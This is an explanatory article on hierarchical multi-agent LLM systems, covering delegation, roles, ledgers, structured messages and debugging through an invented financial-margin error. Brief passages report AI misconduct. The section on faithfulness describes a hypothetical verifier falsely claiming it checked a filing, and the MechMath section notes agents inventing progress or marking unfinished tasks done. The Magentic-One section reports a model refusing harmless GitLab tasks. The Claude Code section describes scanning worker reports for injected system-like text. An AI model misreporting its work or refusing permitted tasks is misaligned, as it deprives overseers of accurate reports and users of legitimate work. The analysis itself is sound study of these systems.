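# Hierarchical multi-agent LLM systems: division of roles, structured messages, transparency and debugging

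## What is a hierarchical system of LLM agents, and what would make it transparent?

A hierarchical system of LLM agents is software in which one large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text, directs others. The directing model splits a task into parts, passes them to other models and combines their results into an answer. Companies build such systems for web research, programming, customer support and financial analysis. Because the agents exchange work as readable messages, many builders also expect that a person will be able to see what happened and find the mistake when a run goes wrong.

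### Agents, tool calls and contexts

An LLM receives text and produces text. The text it receives at a given step, called its context, includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the exchange so far and any documents the surrounding software has inserted. The context window limits the length of this text. A model can use only its context and what it learned in training, so if two models work on the same task, one has access to the other's work only when software copies that work into its context.

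Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that an LLM can only produce text. To let a model search the web or run a calculation, developers describe a set of tools in its instructions. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its parameters. The surrounding software, which holds the passwords and the program code, executes the call and adds the result to the context for the model's next step. Both the call and the result can go into a log.

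The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Weber notes that some authors apply it to any component that answers a prompt, while others require tool use, planning or some control over the order of events. In *Building effective agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's essay of the same name, Willison complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. Anthropic's essay distinguishes workflows, in which developers fix the sequence of model calls in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process.

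For studying whole systems, the useful sense is a language model run in a loop. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give an agent four parts: the LLM that does the reasoning, a set of possible tool calls, a memory, and a decision function π that maps the history so far to the next action. One turn of the loop looks like this:

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

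The agent chooses an action *a* based on its history *h*. The environment *E* returns an observation *o*, and the software appends both *a* and *o* to the history. When the history outgrows the context window, the software truncates it, so late in a long run the agent may be working without a record of its early steps.

A single-agent system has one such loop and one continuous history. By this definition, Kim and colleagues still count an agent that criticises its own draft, or that has many tools, as one agent. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as two or more LLMs working on one task, each typically with its own role. Counting models can mislead, though, because the same model can fill every role. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines it more exactly as several instances of a model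 running with separate conversation contexts and coordinated by code.

Anthropic illustrates the difference with a support agent that must look up a customer's order while diagnosing a technical fault. Working alone, the agent pulls more than 2,000 tokens of order history into its context (a token is a word or a piece of one) and carries them through the rest of the diagnosis. A separate lookup agent can read the same history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. This keeps the support agent's context short, but the agent never sees what the summary left out. Kim and colleagues treat this as the field's basic trade-off. A single agent has its full history at every step, while a multi-agent system must compress what each agent has learned into messages, which loses information.

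### Who may message whom

For a controlled comparison of designs, Kim and colleagues sorted systems into five arrangements according to which agents may exchange messages.

| Arrangement | Who may message whom | How the system reaches a result |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody; there is one agent | The agent decides |
| Independent | Each worker sends its output to an aggregator; workers have no contact with each other | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them |
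| Centralized | The orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker; workers have no contact with each other | The orchestrator combines the workers' results, over one or more rounds |
| Decentralized | Every agent may message every other | The agents debate until they reach a consensus |
| Hybrid | As in centralized, plus limited messages between workers | The orchestrator decides, after some exchange among the workers |

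An orchestrator with five workers needs five channels, while six agents that may all message each other need fifteen. The centralized design therefore gives an observer a single place to watch, but it also creates a bottleneck. According to Kim and colleagues, the orchestrator's powers determine how the workers' outputs are combined, whether the orchestrator can override a worker, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when the system stops.

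They also separate communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing the work). In a centralized system, the orchestrator coordinates by splitting the task and monitoring progress, while agents use messages to share findings. In a decentralized debate, agents use the same messages to share findings and direct the work, so a person reading the log would presumably find it harder to tell who decided what.

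Authors disagree about which of these arrangements to call "hierarchical". *InconLens* (2026) and *DiLLS* (2026), two studies of tools for diagnosing agent systems, call a system centralized if one coordinator directs all the agents, as in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents for web pages, files and code. They call a system hierarchical if it has several levels, with higher agents delegating to lower ones. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, drew the same distinction in its 2025 documentation, using "supervisor" for one level and "hierarchical" for a supervisor of supervisors. It recommended the hierarchical design once a single supervisor has too many agents to manage. Kim and colleagues, however, describe the centralized design itself as hierarchical.

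The broader usage is more practical for questions of transparency, because in both cases workers take assignments from above and report upward. A centralized system is a hierarchy one level deep, and a hybrid system is a hierarchy in which workers can also communicate directly. An independent system is not a hierarchy, because its aggregator only collects results. People also mostly build hierarchies in this broad sense. Among published case studies of deployed systems on one framework platform, Weber found that the two most frequent designs in 2025 were centrally controlled. In one, an orchestrator plans and delegates; in the other, a central agent only matches each request to a specialist.

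### Where the designs came from

People divided problems among cooperating programs long before LLMs. According to Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, the first blackboard system, in which specialist modules post partial solutions to a shared store, was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that evolved between 1971 and 1976. In the contract net, which Smith described in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), a computer announced a task, idle computers bid for it, and the announcer awarded the contract and became its manager. The messages had named slots, including one for who could bid and one for the form of the bid. A contractor could split its task and become a manager in turn, so a hierarchy formed around each task and no machine had a permanent rank. Later systems used formal languages with message types such as "inform"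 and "request", which Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Self-Talk*, consider machine-readable but too brittle for open-ended work. LLMs removed that restriction by letting agents write to each other in ordinary prose. In 2023, frameworks such as ChatDev and MetaGPT gave LLMs the roles of staff in a software company. ChatDev put designers, coders and testers under senior management agents.

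### An invented case: the operating margin

Prose messages have no required fields, so a sender can leave out information the receiver needs. Suppose a user asks whether a firm's operating margin, its operating income divided by its revenue, rose from last year's 12%. Revenue is $4.2 million, which the company's filing lists as 4,200 because it states amounts in thousands. Operating income is $0.63 million. The true margin is 0.63 / 4.2, or 15%, so it rose.

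The system has an orchestrator, a strategist that writes the plan, two workers that look up figures, an analyst and a verifier. The run goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator asks the strategist for a plan.
2. The strategist writes it: find revenue, find operating income, divide, check.
3. The orchestrator assigns the work.
4. Worker A reports revenue as "4,200", without a unit.
5. Worker B reports operating income as "0.63".
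6. The analyst divides 0.63 by 4,200 and gets 0.015%.
7. The verifier approves the result.
8. The orchestrator tells the user that the margin fell.

The analyst's arithmetic is correct. Worker A copied the figure exactly from the filing, and worker B's figure is correct if read as millions. But the result is too small by a factor of a thousand, and the user gets the opposite of the correct answer.

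### Four properties that come apart

People who call a system like this "transparent" may have any of four things in mind.

*Transparency* is how much an observer can tell from the available record about what the system did and why. *Reliability* is how consistently the system completes its tasks correctly. A system can have either without the other. One that answers 99 margin questions out of 100 correctly and keeps no log is reliable but opaque, because an auditor has nothing to examine. The run above is transparent, because every message was saved and anyone can read "4,200", "0.63" and "0.015%" in order, but its answer is wrong.

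*Faithfulness* is whether an agent's account of its reasoning or actions matches what actually produced them. Suppose the verifier in step 7 writes that it compared both figures with the filing, although it never opened the filing. The message is legible but false, and a log of tool calls would show this because it would contain no call that fetched the filing. If the verifier instead claims to have redone the division without a tool, the log could not confirm or refute that.

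*Debuggability* is how easily a developer can locate a failure, reproduce it and fix it. A complete log helps a developer locate a failure but may do little to help reproduce it. LLMs often give different outputs for the same input, and web pages change, so a developer who reruns the margin question may get 15% and learn nothing about why the first run failed.

Practitioners disagree about what transparency should cover. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent tools and used them in their daily work. One wanted users to know a tool's limits. Another wanted to see, at every moment, what an agent knew when it made a decision, because "that's where some corruption could happen." A third listed what information the agents fetched and why, how they picked a tool, and what they passed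 to each other. Others mentioned open code that outsiders could rerun, or audits in sensitive domains.

Naik and colleagues group these wishes by audience (developers, users, and those responsible for governance) and warn that serving one audience can hurt another. Detail that a developer needs may overwhelm a user, and a simplified view for users may hide what an auditor needs. In the margin case, the two figures with their units would serve a user well, while a developer would want the full context that worker A had when it wrote "4,200". The catch-22 in the title comes from a participant who thought transparency crucial for long-term trust but doubted that adopters would ask for it before they had seen the system work. Another said that developers usually start thinking about it when something goes wrong. Thirteen people in one company cannot show how common these views are, but they do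 show that a claim of transparency means little without a specified audience.

### The claim that hierarchy improves all of them

Advocates of splitting work among agents commonly claim that it makes a system easier to develop, test and debug, and also more reliable. HappyRobot's *Inside AI Agent Orchestration*, a vendor's page for business customers, argues that a team of specialised agents is easier to test and supervise than one agent that does everything, and that failures are easier to trace when each agent has a definite role. LangChain likewise told developers that separate agents are easier to develop, test and maintain. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, adds that testing and debugging can focus on individual agents, and presents multi-agent designs as a way to handle complex tasks "reliably".

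*ROMA* (2026) presents a framework that grows a tree of subtasks. At every node, one component decides whether the task is small enough to do directly. If it is not, a planner splits it, and an aggregator later merges the results. Because every node follows the same procedure, the log of a run has the same shape as the tree, which should let a developer find an error deep in one branch. *ROMA* contrasts this with the unstructured logs that open-source agent systems typically produce. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) also links explicit messages between agents to easier debugging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that redundancy improves reliability, because a second agent can verify, criticise or redo the work of the first, whereas a single agent is a single point of failure. Such arguments tend to assume that the messages faithfully reflect what the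 agents did.

Each of these arguments has some merit, but the margin case shows how each can fail. Worker A would pass a test of reporting the figure printed in the filing, and the analyst would pass a test of division. The fault lies in what passed between them, which tests of individual agents don't cover. A verifier also provided a second check, but it approved the result. A single agent leaves readable records too, since software can log its tool calls and their results. A hierarchy has to offer something better than that log to count as more transparent.

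Naik and colleagues argue that dependencies between agents deepen the "black box" effect by making it hard to trace how one agent influenced another. Anthropic recommends the orchestrator design for some purposes, but warns that every added agent is another potential point of failure and source of unexpected behaviour. It describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt.

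Microsoft's guide credits the group chat, in which all agents and any humans involved write into one accumulating thread, with transparency and auditability. Those benefits come from the shared thread, which a hierarchy does not automatically have. LangChain described it as common practice for agents to add only their final messages to the shared list, which leaves out intermediate steps such as tool calls. In the margin case, the shared list would then contain "4,200" but nothing from the filing about thousands.

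## How do orchestrator, strategist and worker agents divide a task?

Dividing a task in a hierarchical system also divides the information, because each worker usually starts with an almost empty context. In the margin case, worker A could read in the filing that amounts were in thousands, but the analyst had only the number "4,200".

### One cycle of delegation

In outline, most hierarchical systems run some version of this loop:

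```
plan, facts = strategist(request, worker_descriptions)
reports = [];  stalls = 0
repeat:
    status = orchestrator.check(request, plan, facts, reports)
    if status.complete or budget_spent: leave the loop
    if status.no_progress: stalls = stalls + 1
    if stalls > limit:
        plan, facts = strategist(request, facts, reports)
        stalls = 0
    for each assignment in orchestrator.assign(plan, reports):
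        worker = new_agent(instructions, tools, assignment)
        reports.add(worker.run())      # only the final report returns
return orchestrator.answer(request, reports)
```

The strategist and the orchestrator may be two agents, or one agent acting at two steps. The table shows the margin case at each step of the loop, assuming every worker starts with a fresh context.

| Step | Agent | What it has in its context | What it lacks |
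|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request and plan | Strategist | The user's question; a short description of each worker | The filing, which no agent has opened yet |
| Write assignments | Orchestrator | The question, the plan, any earlier reports | The filing |
| Look up revenue | Worker A | Its assignment; the filing, once it opens it | Worker B's figure; the user's question, unless the assignment repeats it |
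| Divide | Analyst | "4,200" and "0.63" | The filing and its note about thousands |
| Check | Verifier | The result and whatever the orchestrator forwards | The filing, unless the verifier opens it |
| Replan, continue or stop | Orchestrator | The plan and all the reports | The workers' intermediate steps |

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. The orchestrator first decides which tools fit, how many workers to use and what each should do. It saves this plan outside its context because the software truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan might be lost. It then starts three to five workers at once. Each worker searches, judges the results and adjusts its next query, then returns its findings. The orchestrator combines them and decides whether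 to start more workers, change its approach or stop. At the end, a separate citation agent searches the documents for passages that support each claim in the finished report.

Anthropic prompts the orchestrator to do any quick preliminary investigation itself and leave extensive tool calls to the workers (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*, a blog post about this system that quotes the prompt at length). The orchestrator therefore often judges a report without having read the pages behind it.

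A worker may have no information about the task beyond its assignment, so a vague assignment can lead to misdirected or duplicated work. Anthropic at first let its orchestrator write short assignments, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then researched the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both researched supply chains in 2025. The orchestrator now has to give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

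Lecture slides from UT Austin turn this list into a contract with four fields. In their example, a worker must find out why a PDF of a schedule is out of date. It must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, without editing anything. It may search two folders, and it must stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes. In the margin case, an output format that asked for "revenue, with currency and scale" would probably have prevented the error.

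The orchestrator must also decide how many workers a task needs. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 workers for a simple query. Anthropic therefore added rules to the prompt. A simple fact gets one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research gets more than ten workers. Under these rules, the margin question would hardly need more than one agent.

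Anthropic also found that small changes to the orchestrator can alter the workers' behaviour unpredictably. A developer who edits the orchestrator's prompt therefore has to test the workers again, even though their instructions have not changed. This weakens the argument that developers can test each agent in a hierarchy separately.

### Keeping the plan apart from the assignments

In Anthropic's system, the plan is mainly a reminder that the orchestrator writes to itself. The plan has a more formal role in Microsoft's *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). Its orchestrator plans in an outer loop and assigns work in an inner loop, and it keeps a separate written record, or ledger, for each loop.

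In the outer loop, the orchestrator maintains the *task ledger*, which lists the facts it was given or has verified, the facts to look up, the facts to derive and its educated guesses. Labelling the guesses lets the orchestrator use what the model remembers from training without presenting it as established. The orchestrator then reads a description of each worker and writes a plan in ordinary prose, naming an agent for each step.

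In the inner loop, the orchestrator fills in the *progress ledger* by answering five questions before every assignment:

1. Has the team fully satisfied the request?
2. Is it repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent get?

A counter goes up whenever the orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress. In the experiments, the orchestrator carried on until the counter exceeded two. It then returned to the outer loop, wrote down what might have gone wrong, updated its facts and guesses, and revised the plan. The software then cleared every agent's context, so anything the workers needed from the first attempt had to be in the ledger. A run ended when the orchestrator judged the request satisfied or the system reached a limit on time or attempts. The orchestrator then reviewed the full transcript and gave an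 answer or its best guess.

Magentic-One's workers have more information about the whole task than workers that receive only an assignment. According to *AgentX* (2025), which compares the system with two other designs, every worker gets the fact sheet and the plan. A worker passes on only its reflection on what its tools returned, not its whole context. The web-browsing agent is a partial exception because it reports each new page state with a written description and a screenshot. In the margin case, a screenshot of the filing's table might well have shown the orchestrator the words "in thousands", even if the worker's description left them out.

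An observer can compare a separate plan with the log of what the agents did. The plan in the margin case contained the step "check", which doesn't specify what to check against. If the log showed that the verifier approved the result without opening the filing, the observer couldn't tell whether the verifier had done its job. If the strategist had written "compare both figures with the filing", the missing tool call would be a clear departure from the plan.

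An agent that departs from the plan has not always made a mistake. Fourney and colleagues treat the plan as a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the workers have to follow exactly. The orchestrator may also revise the plan several times during a run, so an observer needs every version and the time of each change to compare the plan fairly with what the agents did.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system with a similar orchestrator, but the user must approve the plan before work starts. During execution, the orchestrator writes a progress ledger for each step. If it decides the plan needs to change, it asks the user to approve the change. A departure from an approved plan is more informative than a departure from one nobody approved, because a person agreed to the original.

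*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) introduced a task ledger for agents doing mathematical research, stored outside their contexts. Each entry has an ID, a task description, an owner and a status. The orchestrator can look up the state of the work there instead of relying on a long conversation, and software checks that every pending task has an owner. *MechMath Agent Team* argues that this stops agents from inventing progress in ambiguous prose. A status field removes the ambiguity, but an agent can still mark an unfinished task "done", and a check for empty fields would not catch this.

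Separate planning is most useful when a run may exceed the context window, when a person must approve the plan, or when a developer wants a stronger model to do the planning. On short tasks it mostly adds steps. Magentic-One did better relative to rival systems on hard tasks than on easy ones. Fourney and colleagues suspect that its fixed overhead helps on long tasks but adds chances for error on short ones.

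They also replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should speak next. On GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools, performance fell by 31%. The simpler orchestrator had no ledgers, plan, progress checks, loop detection or explicit instructions to workers. The experiment shows that these features help in combination, but not how much the plan contributed.

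### Workers in Claude Code

In late 2026, for example, the agent in the main conversation with the user acts as the orchestrator in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers define each worker, which Anthropic calls a subagent, in a text file containing a name, a description and instructions. The orchestrator uses the descriptions to decide when to delegate, and writes the worker a message summarising the task.

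According to Anthropic's documentation, a new worker's context contains its own instructions, the task message and details of its environment, such as the working directory. It usually also contains the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. It does not contain the conversation with the user or the files the main agent has already read. Two built-in workers, Explore and Plan, start without the standing instructions or the snapshot, which makes them faster and cheaper. The main agent may therefore have to repeat a user's rule, such as "ignore this folder", in the task message for these workers to receive it.

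Only the worker's final report goes back to the main agent. By default the worker runs in the background, and its report arrives as a notification while the main conversation continues. Before the report arrives, software scans it for text that imitates system messages, which the worker may have copied from a web page. The scan does not check whether the content is malicious or true. A header warns that any instructions or approvals in the report come from the worker and carry no authority from the user.

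Claude Code saves each worker's transcript in a separate file, which it keeps for 30 days by default and doesn't alter when it condenses the main conversation. The transcripts can therefore contain information that the orchestrator never received. If the margin system worked this way, worker A's transcript would include the words "in thousands", while the main conversation would show only "4,200".

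A worker can also start other workers, up to three layers below the main conversation by default. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a verifier for each problem it finds. Agents at the lowest layer don't have the tool for starting workers, so they have to do the work themselves. In an interactive session, each worker waits for reports from the workers below it, and only the top worker's summary returns to the main conversation. A figure found at the third layer therefore passes through three reports, and any of the three agents could leave out the figure's unit.

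The main agent can resume a finished worker with its full history, while a new assignment creates a new worker with no memory of earlier ones. Claude Code also offers a *fork*, a worker that inherits the main agent's entire conversation, instructions, tools and model. Anthropic recommends forks for tasks where any other worker would need too much background. A fork has no separate role and differs from the main agent only in its task.

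### What a role changes

A developer can give an agent a role, such as verifier, by changing its instructions, its tools and permissions, its starting context, or its underlying model. Experiments so far suggest that a job title in the instructions matters less than the other three changes.

#### Instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked swarms of up to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. The swarms ran for 12 hours, and each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. In the baseline version, the researchers simply told the agents to form teams and work together. In the second, they specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In the third, they named one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments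 from it.

The choice of prompt made little difference. All three versions produced bad games, which did not run at human speed and had baffling interfaces and steep learning curves.

The choice of model made a large difference to how the agents coordinated. The researchers measured what share of the proposed code changes each swarm merged into the main version of the game, and how much agents worked on each other's files. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 swarm proposed 980, but both left most of them open. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 swarm merged most of its changes while its agents worked on each other's files.

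This is only weak evidence against hierarchy. If every version fails at a task, we can't learn much from it about which form of organisation is better. Anthropic's charts average the two measures over all three prompts, so they do not show whether having a CEO affected merging. The hierarchy also existed only in the prompt, and Anthropic mentions no special tools or permissions for the CEO. It does not report a comparison with a single agent, or any measure of how easily a person could trace a fault.

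#### Tools and permissions

Software can enforce limits on tools, whereas a model may ignore its instructions. In one of Anthropic's examples for Claude Code, a worker has instructions to refuse any request that would change a database, and a script also checks each command before it runs and blocks any that would write data. Developers have to choose such limits carefully. Another example worker, a code reviewer, has no tools for editing or writing files but can still change them through the command line.

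Fourney and colleagues tested the value of individual workers by removing them from Magentic-One. Performance on GAIA fell by 21% to 39%, with the largest drop when they removed the agent that reads files. But removing a worker also removed its tools, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of a specialist from the value of its tools. The remaining agents sometimes compensated for the missing worker. For example, when no remaining agent could run code, the file-reading agent read the program and worked out what it would print.

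#### Context

Agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to do the same thing. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started all the agents at once, and 18 of the 30 created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". Giving agents different contexts should make them behave less alike, but then no agent has all the facts.

In another experiment, Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The evidence all the agents shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models only 17% to 36%. These agents discussed the choice and voted as equals, so an orchestrator that asked each one for its facts might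 do better.

Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, asked whether roles need separate agents. If every agent in a system uses the same model, one agent can play all the roles in turn. The software appends the next role's instructions to the conversation at each change of role. In the margin case, the model would still have the filing's note about thousands in its context when it did the division as the analyst.

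They prove that one agent will produce the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents under three conditions:

- Tools always give the same result for the same input.
- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and tool results.
- The model picks its words deterministically, or both versions use the same random numbers.

The proof works because the same model receives the same text at every step, so it applies only if the separate agents would all have seen the same history. In many hierarchical systems, the workers see very little of it.

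A single conversation can also be cheaper. A model has to process its context before it writes anything, but software can store the intermediate results for text that the model has already processed, in what engineers call a KV cache. Let Lₜ be the length of the context at step t, ΔLₜ the part that is new since the previous step, and gₜ the text the model generates. The costs are then proportional to:

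separate agents: Σ (Lₜ + gₜ)
one agent: Σ (ΔLₜ + gₜ)

For example, if three roles each add 1,000 tokens to a history that they all need, separate agents process 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 tokens of input, while one agent processes 3,000. Using one agent saves no tokens if the separate agents' contexts don't overlap.

Xu and colleagues tested this with workflows from two automatic design methods: AFlow, an existing one, and OneFlow, their own, which favours fewer agents with longer instructions. They ran each workflow both ways on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. These are the average scores over three runs, in per cent:

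| Test | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

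Xu and colleagues conclude that one agent matches or slightly exceeds the multi-agent version. This holds for OneFlow's workflows but not for AFlow's, where the single agent did worse on four of the six tests. On HotpotQA it scored 3.7 points lower, a gap far larger than the variation between runs.

The savings are also less certain than they look, because the researchers calculated costs for an ideal cache instead of taking them from bills. By that calculation, one agent cost about a third less than separate agents on AFlow's workflows and a fifth less on OneFlow's over the six tests. The researchers measured speed directly only with Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval. Switching from separate agents to one cut the time for AFlow's workflow from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds but raised it for OneFlow's from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds, and OneFlow's handled about 30% fewer problems per second. Accuracy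 rose from 86.8% to 90.5% for AFlow and from 87.0% to 87.4% for OneFlow.

Dividing the task into steps seems to have helped, but giving the steps to separate agents made little difference. The single agent, which still followed the steps of the workflow, scored 81% to 82% on DROP, compared with 66% when the same model answered directly and 79% when it reasoned step by step before answering. A single agent's log can also record which role was active at each step, so organising a log by role does not require a hierarchy.

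The study does not cover several reasons for using separate workers. A single conversation handles one role at a time, so the roles cannot work in parallel, and everything has to fit into one context window. A verifier in the same conversation has also already read the reasoning it is supposed to check, which a developer may want to avoid. UT Austin's slides describe isolation as "an information design choice" that does not automatically improve quality.

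#### The underlying model

Xu and colleagues' method also cannot reproduce a system that mixes models, because different models can't share a cache. They tested mixing models only in a pilot, using an automatically designed workflow that combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The workflow scored 85.5% on DROP, between the best results with GPT-4o mini alone (83.1%) and Haiku alone (87.5%). Xu and colleagues still expect well-designed mixtures to be useful, for instance by sending simple tasks to a small model and hard ones to a strong one.

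Fourney and colleagues tried something similar in Magentic-One. They used o1-preview, a model trained for reasoning, for the outer planning loop and for writing code, and kept GPT-4o for the other agents. The score on GAIA's test questions rose from 32% to 38%, with a margin of error of more than five points on each figure. Because two roles changed at once, we can't tell whether better planning or better code was responsible. The new model also introduced a problem on WebArena, a test that uses copies of real kinds of websites. It refused 26% of the tasks on GitLab, a site for managing code, including harmless ones such as creating a group and adding members to it.

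## What does structured messaging let a reader or a program check?

In most hierarchical systems, a worker passes on only what it puts in its report, so the form of the report matters. Agents can write in free prose, in standard documents with fixed headings, or in structured messages, whose named fields follow a schema that developers set in advance.

A program can't easily tell whether a number in prose has a unit. In a document with standard headings, it can check that every heading is present but can check little of the text under them. In a structured message, each field has a type and sometimes a list of allowed values, so a program can check every field before the next agent reads the message.

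### Worker A's report in two forms

In step 4 of the margin case, worker A might have written:

> Revenue for 2025 was 4,200, according to the company's annual filing.

The sentence reads well, and a reader could easily overlook the missing unit. Here is the same report as a record in JSON, a common text format for named fields:

```
{
  "figure": "revenue",
  "value": 4200,
  "unit": "USD thousand",
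  "period": "2025",
  "source": "Annual filing, income statement: 'Revenue 4,200'",
  "confidence": 0.95
}
```

Suppose the schema requires all six fields, with a number for the value, "USD", "USD thousand" or "USD million" for the unit, and a confidence between 0 and 1. If worker A leaves out the unit, a program rejects the record and sends back an error. Worker A still has the filing in its context, so unlike the analyst at the next step, it can find the words "in thousands" and fill in the field.

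With units on both figures, a program can also convert them to dollars before anyone divides, which gives the correct margin of 15%. The program can refuse to divide two figures from different years. But many errors would still get through:

| Error in worker A's record | Does a schema check catch it? | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| No unit | Yes, the field is required | |
| "about 4,200" as the value | Yes, it is not a number | |
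| Confidence of 7 | Yes, it is out of range | |
| "USD million" instead of "USD thousand" | No, both are on the list | Comparison with the filing or with last year's revenue |
| Last year's figure with this year's label | No | Comparison with the filing |
| An invented source | No, any text will pass | A program that opens the source and looks for the quoted line |
| Overstated confidence | No | Comparison of many past reports with the correct answers |

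The wrong unit is the most awkward of these errors because it repeats the original mistake. If worker A writes "USD million", revenue becomes $4.2 billion and the margin is again 0.015%, even though the record is complete and valid. A developer could add a rule that flags any revenue more than ten times last year's. This would catch the error but also flag a correct report about a firm that had grown that fast, so a person would have to check.

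A program can confirm that the quoted line is in the filing, but this doesn't show that worker A chose the right line. The quoted line might give a subsidiary's revenue, for example. The confidence score is a number that the model wrote. A schema doesn't check faithfulness, meaning whether such statements match what the agent did.

A human reader can also notice an empty unit field much more easily than a missing word in a fluent sentence. The reader can compare the two workers' records line by line and go straight to the quoted source. An auditor examining 500 runs can list every figure recorded in thousands, which would be slow if the messages were in prose.

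Fixed fields may leave no room, though, for a finding the developer did not expect. If the filing restates last year's revenue, for example, the comparison with 12% may no longer be valid, and the record above has no field for that. A free-text "notes" field would solve the problem, but it would add prose that no program can check. A full record may also look more reliable than it is, since worker A has to fill in every field whether or not it checked anything.

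Developers can enforce a schema after the model has written its message or while it is writing. In the first approach, a program validates the finished message and has the model try again if validation fails. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* calls such retries expensive, slow and uncertain to succeed, though it describes a company that sells the alternative, constrained decoding. In constrained decoding, software blocks any token that would break the schema, so Worker A cannot omit the unit. But if Worker A has not found the unit, it must still write one of the three allowed values. That guess would pass validation, whereas a program would have caught a missing unit. A sensible schema would therefore also allow "unknown", so that the orchestrator can send a worker back to the filing.

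### Documents in MetaGPT

The idea of giving LLM agents standard documents goes back at least to *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a software company. The paper compares conversation between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time someone repeats it. Its agents therefore pass on documents in a format specific to each role. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into lists of files, data structures and interfaces, and a project manager assigns the work. Engineers then write the code and a tester checks it.

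The agents publish these documents to a shared message pool, similar to the blackboard systems of the 1970s. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts only when it has received them all. A person inspecting a run should therefore be able to work out which documents an engineer agent had when it wrote a file.

On seven software tasks, human raters gave MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 for how well they ran, compared with 2.25 for ChatDev, whose agents communicate through dialogue. People had to correct MetaGPT's code 0.83 times per project on average and ChatDev's 2.5 times. MetaGPT used about 31,000 tokens per project and ChatDev about 19,000.

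Hong and colleagues attribute part of MetaGPT's advantage over ChatDev to structured documents, but the two systems also differ in their roles, workflow and testing. In early versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewing the code overlooked errors, so the researchers had the engineer agent run its own tests and try again up to three times. Without this step, MetaGPT's programs still scored 3.67 for how well they ran, but people had to make 2.25 corrections, nearly as many as for ChatDev. Most of the reduction in human corrections therefore seems to have come from running the code.

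The researchers also removed roles one at a time, on two tasks. An engineer working alone scored 1.0 for how well the code ran, and the full team of four scored 4.0. But removing the architect also removes its document, so this experiment cannot separate the value of the documents from that of the agents who wrote them. The researchers did not test a version in which the same agents wrote in ordinary prose.

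### Message format and hierarchy in TalkHier

Wang, Moriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically*, did run a version with ordinary prose. Their system, TalkHier, defines each message from agent *i* to agent *j* at step *t* as three pieces of text:

cᵢⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ = (Mᵢⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾, Bᵢⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾, Iᵢⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾)

*M* is the message itself, such as an instruction. *B* is the background, which includes the details of the problem and the decisions so far. *I* is the intermediate output, the work the sender has produced so far. Reports from a worker to its supervisor leave out the background.

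In the margin case, TalkHier's analyst would receive the user's question as background and the figures "4,200" and "0.63" as intermediate output. The fields contain free text, so a program could confirm that the background was present but would not detect the missing unit. Still, an analyst given last year's margin of 12% is more likely to treat 0.015% as suspicious.

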